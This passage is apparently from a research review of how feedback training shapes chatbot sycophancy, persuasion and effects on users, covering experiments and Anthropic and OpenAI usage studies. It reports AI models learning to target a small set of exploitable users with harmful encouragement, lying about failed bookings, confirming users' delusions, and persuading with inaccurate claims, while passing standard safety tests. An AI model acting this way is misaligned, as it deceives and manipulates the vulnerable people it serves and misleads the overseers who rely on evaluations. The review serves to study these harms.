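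In the more important test, the researchers made only 2 percent of users in the emotional support conversations reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and behaved badly mainly towards them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when the descriptions did not call the users gullible.

The exact solution for RLHF helps to explain how so few users could have so much influence. The ideal response to a prompt depends only on the starting model and the rewards for responses to that prompt. If the prompt reveals what kind of person is writing, the approval of the other 98 percent of users does not affect the answer that person gets. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation has a somewhat different objective, but the same reasoning applies.

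Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. They mixed examples from existing safety datasets into the training data, which made little difference even when these examples made up 75 percent of it. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly best, and some harmful behaviour remained because the model could learn it from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In the booking task, the model trained on filtered conversations stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking, which would be harder to detect.

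Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often failed to reveal the problem. When only 2 percent of users rewarded harm, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's. The added safety examples improved the scores without removing the harmful behaviour. A developer who relied on those tests might have concluded that the safeguard worked.

Williams and colleagues decided how the simulated users would respond, so their experiment cannot show how often real users reward harmful replies. They acknowledge that the setup for risky choices was unrealistic. Most conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and attempts to train on longer ones were too unstable to be informative. They argue that their conclusions require only a small minority of real users to reward harmful replies, which seems plausible.

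In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues compared simulated users with real ones by having GPT-4o play each of their participants. As a group, the simulated users ranked the four models much as people did. But when GPT-4o read a participant's real conversations, it identified that person's favourite model only 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. In conversations of their own, simulated users scored 3.4 out of 10 for sycophancy, compared with 1.2 for real people. Models tended to become less sycophantic after a flattering message from a simulated user, but more sycophantic after one from a real person. Simulations like these could therefore overstate or understate the danger.

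Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has fewer opportunities to target hired annotators, because it has no information about the person who will rate its reply. It can exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share. This protection disappears when annotators rate replies in their own conversations, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, or when a company trains on its users' thumbs-up ratings, as OpenAI did in 2025.

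### Similar effects without feedback

A model can also become more sycophantic without training on ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations to sound warmer while trying to keep the same content. They then used supervised training to make five models, including GPT-4o, imitate these replies, with no reward model and no comparisons.

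The warmer models made more mistakes on all four tests. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points, but it grew to about 11 when the user stated a false belief and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness.

To check whether warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. The warm replies were shorter than the originals, but after adjusting for length, warmth training still raised error rates by 7 points. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports that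 instructing two of the models to be warm had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

Ibrahim and colleagues suspected that models learn the connection between warmth and inaccuracy from human writing, where people who want to seem kind often avoid contradicting each other. In RLHF, annotators who reward warmth might therefore make a model less accurate even if they never prefer a false answer. PRISM-X found that people reward relationship-seeking, but it did not measure whether the tuned models made more factual errors.

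The study does not completely separate these effects from RLHF, because all five models were finished chatbots before the warmth training began. Their earlier training may have strengthened the link between warmth and agreement. Still, if developers stopped using human ratings but kept writing examples of a warm, supportive assistant, they could get some of the same problems.

The choice of training examples may matter as much as the warmth. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training also makes models more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such effect when they measured how often their models refused harmful requests, so it may depend on the test or the training data. Cheung and Yang rewrote the users' messages to be less agreeable and paired them with warm replies that calmed the situation,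 which gave the models examples of being kind without giving in. Training on these examples reduced the vulnerability across three experiments on four models. Cheung and Yang studied safety under attack, so their result doesn't show whether the same examples would stop a warm model from confirming a sad user's false beliefs.

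## Experiments on people who use chatbots

Training experiments can show that human ratings make a model more flattering or more persuasive. To find out how such a model affects its users, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot, then compare the groups' beliefs, intentions or wellbeing. If they compared heavy users with light users instead, they might find that heavy users are lonelier without learning whether the chatbot caused the loneliness or lonely people seek out chatbots. Random assignment spreads lonely people about evenly across large groups, so the chatbot probably caused any later difference between them.

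The result also depends on what the comparison group does. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), each participant made ten decisions. They made some after talking for a few minutes to an ordinary chatbot, some after talking to one instructed to help them feel confident in the option they were leaning towards, and the rest without any conversation. Comparing the two chatbots isolates the effect of the extra sycophancy, while comparing either one with no conversation gives the effect of using that chatbot. Many experiments allow only one of these comparisons.

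Researchers often report the size of an effect as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If one person is picked at random from each group, the person from the treated group has the higher score half the time when d is 0, about 56 percent of the time when d is 0.2, and about 64 percent of the time when d is 0.5.

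None of the experiments below gave one group a model from before RLHF and another group the same model afterwards. PRISM-X let people compare models with and without further preference training, but it mainly recorded which model they liked. Most of the other researchers changed the instructions given to a finished chatbot. Such an experiment can show that a behaviour affects people, but showing that human ratings encourage the behaviour requires separate evidence from training.

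### Approval from a chatbot

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines a kind of sycophancy that tests of factual agreement miss. If a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, a chatbot may reply that she did what was right for her. The reply contradicts her statement but tells her what she probably hoped to hear.

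They first compared 11 finished chatbots with people, using 11,587 prompts. Their measure was

endorsement rate = approving responses / (approving responses + disapproving responses)

where a response counts only if it explicitly approves or disapproves of what the user did or plans to do.

| Prompts | People | Chatbots, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for everyday advice | 39% | 48 points higher |
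| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
| 6,560 statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal acts | Not reported | 47% |

The paper summarises these results as chatbots affirming users 49 percent more often than humans did. This figure matches the average of the three results in the last column, so it seems to be a difference in percentage points, not a ratio. If so, the chatbots affirmed users in response to about 87 percent of requests for everyday advice.

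Most responses did not take a clear side, and the approval rates exclude them. For the typical model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 responses about harmful acts explicitly approved or disapproved. If 47 percent of those approved, the model endorsed about a tenth of all the harmful acts, which is still worrying but far below 47 percent. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint reports that chatbots approved far more often than people did, however the researchers counted the unclear responses.

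People score zero in the second row because the researchers kept only posts where the forum had ruled against the author. A reader who sometimes disagreed with the forum would also score above zero. The chatbots had to answer these posts with only a verdict, and they cleared about as many authors as a coin toss would have.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University also questioned the comparison in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026). The main objection, quoted by Simanaitis (2026) in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, is that popular online comments and expert answers may not reflect real social life, in which people flatter one another too. Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single human baseline is right, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had chosen judges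 with no stake in the dispute, and judgements from online crowdworkers led to the same conclusion. They left open how a chatbot would compare with the user's friends.

Participants in the experiments often described the approving chatbot as "objective" or "fair". A friend may well flatter people as much as a chatbot does, but people usually know that a friend is on their side.

### Being right and making amends

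Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit disputes in which the forum's users had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. Participants then read a reply that either approved of their actions or said they were in the wrong. In one experiment the researchers also varied the reply's tone, and in the other they told some participants that a person had written it.

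In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. According to the preprint, both versions of the chatbot were GPT-4o. One had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite. The researchers varied a behaviour that human ratings can encourage, but they did so through wording and instructions rather than by training a model.

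Participants rated how far they had been in the right on a seven-point scale. They also rated how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with approval than with disapproval.

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated author varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
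|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they knew more about those conflicts than a chatbot could. Approval also made participants less likely to apologise or admit fault when they wrote to the other person in the dispute. Half of those who received approval did so, compared with three quarters of those who received disapproval.

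People still preferred the approving replies. They rated these replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the source more, and in the live chat said they were 13 percent more likely to return with similar questions. Training a chatbot on such ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

A warm, informal tone did not change people's judgements of the dispute. Their judgements also did not depend on whether they thought a person or an AI had written the reply, although they trusted the writer more when they thought it was a person. Labelling advice as AI-written would therefore probably do little to protect users. Approval had a stronger effect on participants who saw its source as more objective.

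The experiments' main weakness is that they had no neutral condition. The approving chatbot in the live chat endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots did, while the other condemned whatever the user had done. The approving chatbot may have made people more certain, or the condemning one may have made them less certain, and the averages do not distinguish these effects. Cheng and colleagues explain that they tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. But the experiments also lacked a group that received no advice, so they cannot show whether anyone would have been better off without the chatbot.

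It is also unclear whether every participant owed an apology. Reddit users had judged the imagined disputes, but nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts, and the researchers had asked for ambiguous ones. The researchers measured intentions a few minutes after the conversation and did not follow up to see who reconciled.

In his letter, Meng wrote that the findings establish a causal link between "model alignment strategies" and people's behaviour. This overstates the findings, because the researchers did not vary how a model was trained. The effect of RLHF is probably smaller than the differences in the table. Further preference training in PRISM-X raised sycophancy only slightly, a much smaller change than replacing condemnation with approval.

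### Friends and family by comparison

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes the neutral comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked. In one experiment, 1,099 people had a single conversation about a conflict with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that the condemning chatbot may account for part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found. However, the two studies measured different things, and someone can understand the other side and still refuse to apologise.

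In the main experiment, participants who used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who used the neutral one, with averages of 5.51 and 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The effect was small (d = 0.20), but it concerned participants' relationships with other people, not with the chatbot.

A likely reason is that friends and family seemed less understanding by comparison. People who used the neutral chatbot felt more understood by humans than by the chatbot by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points for people who used the sycophantic one. Once the researchers accounted for this gap statistically, they could no longer detect a separate effect of sycophancy on satisfaction. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because some unmeasured trait might affect both how understood people feel and how satisfied they are.

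When 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with about a third expected by chance. A developer who trained a chatbot on these choices would reinforce sycophancy, which left people slightly less satisfied with human company. The study set the chatbots' behaviour directly and did not test whether feedback training produces it.

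### Moral judgements after two weeks

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's moral judgments. The researchers recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and asked them to rate, on a nine-point scale, how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. After each rating, participants talked for five minutes with a finished chatbot built on ByteDance's Doubao model. The chatbot was instructed to change the rating for four of the acts, and made small talk about subjects such as cats and dogs after the other four.

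The chatbot argued for a more lenient view if a participant's rating was above five, and for a stricter one if it was below five. Participants re-rated the acts immediately afterwards, and 47 did so again 14 to 16 days later.

| Conversation | Before | Just after | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Arguments for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
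| Small talk (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues describe these effects as large. For arguments in favour of leniency, they report a d of 0.83 just after the conversation and 1.05 two weeks later. For strictness, they report 1.58 at first and later 2.07 in the abstract but 2.27 in the main text. The abstract also says that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but it would be more accurate to say that they lasted, because the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant.

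Chance may also explain some of the change in ratings. When people rate the same act twice, extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle, so an 8 may become a 7 and a 2 may become a 3. The chatbot always argued in that same direction. The small-talk ratings are not a good check for this drift, because they combine high and low ratings, whose drifts cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this explanation out, but picking the direction of the arguments at random would have been a simpler safeguard.

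Participants found the persuasive chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the one that made small talk. Teng and colleagues conclude that people did not notice the attempt to influence them. This is possible, but they did not base this conclusion on asking participants directly whether they noticed. The persuasive chatbot changed how immoral participants thought the acts were much more consistently than how severely they wanted to punish the wrongdoers.

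### Value priorities after one more task

A chatbot may influence people even if nobody instructs it to persuade them. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to each write advice for strangers about three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

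After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire about their values. The researchers subtracted each person's average rating, so that the scores would show what mattered more to that person and what mattered less. They then calculated

personal focus = (4·O + 3·E)/7 − (C + T)/2

Here O is openness to change, E is self-enhancement (such as success and power), C is conservation (such as security and tradition), and T is self-transcendence (concern for others). A positive score means a person gives more weight to personal interests than to social ones.

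All the groups started slightly on the social side. After the conversations, personal focus rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini, relative to the people who read the fixed text. These effects are small to medium (d between 0.37 and 0.51). By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with a chatbot, the differences had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points and were no longer statistically significant.

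Most of the increase came from self-enhancement. Before the researchers subtracted the averages, ratings for concern for others hardly changed, so participants became more interested in success but not noticeably more selfish. The direction of this change matches Chen and colleagues' finding that chatbots tend to favour growth over connection with others when the two conflict.

Rahman and colleagues tested only finished chatbots, so RLHF may have had nothing to do with this shift. The conversations also took several minutes longer than reading the text. Thinking about a dilemma for longer, or discussing it with another person, might have had the same effect.

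Participants' opinions of the chatbots did not predict whose values shifted. A developer who relied on users' ratings for RLHF would therefore have had no sign that the conversations were influencing those users.

### Why one effect lasted and the other faded

Rahman and colleagues explain why their effect was short-lived by distinguishing a person's lasting ranking of values, which usually changes over years, from the values active during a particular decision. A conversation about a job offer brings ambition to mind, but a new dilemma about family soon brings up other values. They compare this to a magnet that deflects a compass needle only while it is nearby.

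Teng and colleagues gave people arguments about particular acts and later asked about the same acts. Someone who accepted a reason to excuse the manager could remember that reason two weeks later, or could remember the second rating and repeat it. Despite the title of their paper, they did not test whether participants judged new cases differently, so the arguments may have changed some opinions without changing the underlying values. The two results are therefore compatible, because a chatbot may change someone's view of a specific case for weeks but shift their general priorities for only a few minutes.

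A brief shift can still matter if the person makes an important decision while it lasts. For example, someone discussing a job offer with a chatbot may accept the offer before the conversation ends.

### A reward model for political persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues came closer to testing RLHF in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), because they built a reward model and measured its effect on people. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. In most conversations, the model had instructions to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

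To build the reward model, Hackenburg and colleagues collected another 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o and trained a version of GPT-4o to predict how much each reply would change the participant's belief. In later conversations, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies at every turn, and the reward model picked the one it scored as most persuasive. This method, best-of-N selection, leaves the chatbot itself unchanged, and Shapira and colleagues used it to test sycophancy. The reward was based on changes in people's beliefs, whereas RLHF usually rewards their approval.

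The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Change | Added persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining, with the same later training | +1.83 |
| Persuasion reward model added to open models | +2.32 |
| Persuasion reward model added to commercial models | +0.63 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of GPT-4o of August 2024 | +3.50 |
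| Information about the user | +0.43 |
| Instruction to argue with facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | +2.29 |

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of a small model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign or a government could therefore run an effective persuasion operation without a leading company's largest model. Training the open models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had no detectable effect, so the gain came from selecting replies by reward.

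The reward model helped commercial models less. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that those models' replies may be more alike, which would leave fewer distinct replies to choose from. RLHF is known to reduce variety, so it could have made these models harder to optimise further, though the researchers did not test this.

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be about the same size, so the gap in persuasiveness between them probably comes from differences in what OpenAI did after pretraining. Human feedback may have contributed, but OpenAI has not published enough detail to tell. The comparison shows that ordinary product development can change a chatbot's persuasiveness more than a tenfold increase in computing power would.

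Personalisation had little effect, although many people worry that chatbots will exploit personal information. The researchers tried putting a participant's views into the instructions, training on personal data, and using a reward model with access to such data. None of these methods added more than 1 point.

Facts, or claims that sounded like facts, mattered far more. When the researchers instructed the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This is a correlation, but in the open models, where the reward model worked best, it also increased the number of claims.

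Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. As in Wen and colleagues' experiments, a convincing false claim earned as much reward as a true one.

A month after participants talked with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate persuasive effect remained. But the participants were paid, and the chatbot had been instructed to persuade them. The results show what developers or campaigners could achieve deliberately, but they don't measure how much political influence a chatbot has in ordinary use.

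### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that compared this with human influence. Participants had text conversations about British policy with either a human persuader or a finished AI model, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The models were instructed to persuade by giving information, but had no special training.

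The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of whom had been world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some later returned for coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The effects below are in points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

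| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who disagreed with the position at first, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

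The AI's lead seems to come from the speed and length of its replies. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and delayed them by about a minute and a half, it did no better than the coached debaters. People might therefore be harder to persuade in a spoken debate, where nobody can deliver 300 words that quickly.

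People often give higher ratings to longer and more specific answers, and long, dense answers also appear to be more persuasive. A developer who uses RLHF might therefore make a chatbot more persuasive without meaning to. Neither of Hackenburg and colleagues' studies tested this, because they did not compare models before and after RLHF.

The difference also appeared when people were asked to give money. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations for Save the Children. However, the canvassers had to type, and they normally talk to people.

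### Persuasion that corrects false beliefs

A persuasive chatbot can also benefit the person it persuades. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand used personalised conversations with GPT-4 to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. Rahman and colleagues cite this as one of the chatbot effects that have lasted considerably longer than the shift in values they found.

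The experiment used a finished chatbot and did not vary its training. Chatbots can also persuade people to adopt false beliefs as well as to give them up. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this experiment together with research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. Whether a chatbot leaves people better informed therefore depends heavily on what its operator wants.

A chatbot can talk someone out of a conspiracy theory only if it disagrees with them, so if feedback training makes it more sycophantic, it might help fewer people in this way.

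## Records of real use

Researchers design the conversations in experiments, so learning how often a chatbot flatters or directs people in ordinary use requires examining real conversations. The companies that run chatbots hold nearly all of these, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both published studies of their own records. The samples are huge, and the users weren't changing their behavior for a researcher. But the users weren't randomly assigned to different chatbots, and the records don't show what happened to them after they closed the chat.

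### How companies study conversations without reading them

Anthropic uses a tool called Clio, in which a language model reads each conversation and answers fixed questions about it, leaving out private details. Clio discards details that appear in only one or a few conversations, groups similar answers, and writes a summary of each group. Researchers see the summaries and percentages, but not the conversations.

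This protects users but makes the results hard to check. Outsiders cannot obtain the conversations, and Anthropic keeps ordinary ones only for a limited time, so even Anthropic might be unable to repeat an old count. Both companies have published instructions they gave their classifiers (the models that label the conversations), so a competitor could apply the same tests to its own chatbot. In Anthropic's studies, Claude models labelled conversations with Claude. If Claude tends to miss some kind of flattery, the classifier may miss it too.

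In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used this method to find out which values Claude expresses. They sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement more than facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values expressed in Claude's replies, including those only implied. If a user complained that his job did not suit him and Claude suggested reshaping the role, the label might be "personal agency".

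The result was a list of 3,307 values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4 percent of the conversations), professionalism (22.9 percent) and transparency (17.4 percent). Others depended on the subject, such as "healthy boundaries" in advice about relationships. Claude strongly resisted the user's values in 3 percent of conversations, mostly when a request was likely to break Anthropic's rules.

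These values resemble the "helpful, honest, harmless" aims of Claude's training, which suggests that the training carries over to ordinary use. Huang and colleagues had no version of Claude without feedback training for comparison, so they could not tell which part of the training was responsible. Their labels describe what a reply seems to aim at and don't measure its quality. When a user expressed a value, Claude often expressed the same one, which could be a sign of understanding or of sycophancy.

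### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues searched a sample of about 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for ones that might do harm. They define a conversation as disempowering if it leaves someone holding false beliefs, making value judgements that are not their own, or acting against their values. Transcripts seldom show what a person really values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, the risk of such an outcome.

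| Form of potential | Moderate | Severe | Conversations rated moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot supports questionable beliefs | It confirms delusions or supplies invented information | 7,200 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly asks it to judge right and wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | 7,883 |
| Action distortion | The user regularly delegates some significant decisions | The user delegates many decisions in different areas of life | 13,172 |

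A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233. The most common severe form was reality distortion potential, at 0.076 percent of all conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two severe forms still occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Moderate cases were much more common, at 0.5 to 0.9 percent of the whole sample, based on the counts in the table.

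The rates also varied widely by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind. The rate was about 5 percent for health and for society and culture, and below 1 percent for software development, which made up around 40 percent of use. The low overall rate therefore partly reflects how much Claude is used for programming. A chatbot that behaved the same way but attracted mostly lonely people would have a higher rate.

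Reality distortion came mainly from sycophancy, and Claude rarely invented facts. In some of the worst cases, users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude treated coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". These conversations usually escalated because users built new suspicions on each confirmation. In conversations about values, users asked who was right in a quarrel, and Claude called their partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only one side. In the third group, Claude wrote messages to partners and relatives that users apparently sent unchanged.

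The researchers also looked for signs that damage had occurred. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. Another 0.018 percent contained signs that users had acted against their own values, including regret over a message Claude had drafted ("it wasn't me"). Both figures are probably too low, because a user who regrets a message may never return to the conversation to say so.

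The severe rates depend on a classifier that the researchers could test only lightly. A person rated 50 conversations on seven four-level scales. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74 percent of the time and was within one level 96 percent of the time. That agreement is respectable but not enough for measuring rare events. About 1,140 conversations received the severe label for reality distortion. If the classifier wrongly gave that label to 1 in 200 of the conversations it rated, about 550 of the 1,140 would be false alarms, and a test on 50 conversations could not rule this out. The classifier process also likely missed some cases, since the first filter removed about 12 percent of the moderate and severe cases in a separate check. Sharma and colleagues say that their figures are not precise estimates.

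### What users and a reward model preferred

Anthropic keeps conversations longer if users have rated them with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues applied their classifiers to 563,612 of these rated conversations, dating from October 2024 to November 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8 percent overall. For each of the three forms, the rate was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential. Users cannot mark a chatbot down for a distortion they haven't noticed, and the rate was also higher where they had apparently adopted a false belief. It was much lower where there were signs that they had acted against their values.

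A company that used such ratings as a reward, as OpenAI did in April 2025, would risk encouraging these conversations. However, the comparison does not show that users liked the disempowering part, because they were rating a whole conversation and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply.

Timing could also account for some of the difference. Thumbs-up rates rose from about 77 percent in the first seven months to 83 percent afterwards, while disempowerment potential also became more common. If flagged conversations were twice as common in the later months and received the average rating for their month, their overall thumbs-up rate would still be 80.7 percent, about one point above the average for all conversations. The researchers also found the difference within each subject, but the published comparison combines all the months.

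They then tested whether a reward model's scores showed a similar pattern. Claude wrote 3,600 conversations meant to elicit a disempowering reply, and the researchers kept the 360 that most often did so when a model was instructed to validate and direct its users. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of these without such instructions. The researchers applied best-of-N selection to the replies, using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

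Stronger selection did not much change the share of disempowering replies. This is better than users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would suggest, perhaps because Anthropic trained the reward model on more than raw user approval. But a reward that neither favours nor penalises a behaviour does little to remove it, so a model that already tends to take over people's decisions may keep doing so.

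The label "disempowering" also covers some harmless replies. In one example, a tired user with a deadline, who had eaten nothing by 1pm, asked the chatbot to "just decide for me". Both replies told the user to stop and eat. The reply labelled disempowering gave a short list of orders, while the other added that the user knew the situation best. The reward model scored the list of orders 0.98 points higher. If its scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, it predicted that 73 percent of annotators would prefer that reply, and that preference seems reasonable. The researchers acknowledge that the model grading the replies sometimes labelled identical advice differently because one reply included a phrase like this.

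### The increase during 2025

Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June. The rate stayed below 10 percent. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but if the new models were the only cause, the rate would probably have jumped suddenly rather than risen over several months.

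A change in subjects explains at most part of the rise. People rated more conversations about personal matters as the year went on, but the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or more vulnerable people may have started to give ratings. The share of rated conversations showing moderate vulnerability, such as acute distress or a serious illness in the family, had risen to about 4 percent by November 2025. Better models could also have raised the rate without treating anyone differently. If Claude's code failed less often, fewer programmers would complain, and personal conversations would make up a larger share of those rated.

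Sharma and colleagues also compared each subject's monthly popularity with its monthly rate of disempowerment potential. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health, where the two rose and fell together closely, and −0.92 for software development, where one tended to rise as the other fell. The mental health result might mean that people are drawn to conversations with disempowerment potential, but any two quantities that both rise over 14 months will be correlated.

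The researchers do not attribute the increase to any one cause. Even if they could trace it to a new model, they would still have to separate the effect of its feedback training from everything else that had changed.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI has studied emotional conversations more directly. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran 25 classifiers on more than 3 million conversations. Some checked whole conversations for signs of loneliness or dependence, and others checked for particular acts, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling someone "honey".

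The researchers focused on people who talked to ChatGPT aloud, comparing a random sample of them with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of the voice feature on at least one day. Even most power users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The emotional signs were concentrated in the top tenth of users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations, a pattern that an average over all users would hide.

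The researchers also collected 4,076 answers to a pop-up survey. Only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend. Among the roughly 400 respondents who had enough conversations in English, those who called ChatGPT a friend also triggered the emotional classifiers more often. This agreement between the survey answers and the classifiers is reassuring, although people chose whether to answer the survey.

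Voice conversations are not typical of ChatGPT. In an earlier sample, most of the classifiers detected emotional signs 3 to 10 times as often in speech as in text. Phang and colleagues also could not tell whether a user's growing emotional use came from the model's behaviour or from events in the user's life. In a 28-day trial they ran alongside this study, people who used ChatGPT more also ended up lonelier, but participants chose how much to use it.

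### Signs of crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI described its work on three kinds of sensitive conversation (psychosis or mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI) and estimated how common they were. The shares of users below are from Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, and the shares of messages are from The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper, and the technology news site DIGIT. The last column assumes 800 million weekly users.

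| Sign in the conversation | Weekly users | Messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

These figures are based on what people wrote, not on diagnoses. EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* reports OpenAI's caution that such conversations are hard to detect and measure. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If the rates had not changed, about 1.35 million people a week would then have shown signs of suicidal planning or intent.

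The estimates also do not show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition worse. According to the Australian Psychological Society, OpenAI pointed out that mental illness exists in every society. Some of these people would have been in crisis anyway, and a chatbot may have persuaded some of them to get help.

These estimates cannot be combined with OpenAI's test results to work out how many real conversations go wrong. DIGIT reports that an updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 92 percent of test cases involving psychosis, mania or similar emergencies. But in an addendum to GPT-5's system card (a report on the model's safety tests), OpenAI explains that it built its mental health tests around cases its models were handling badly, so their error rates do not represent average use.

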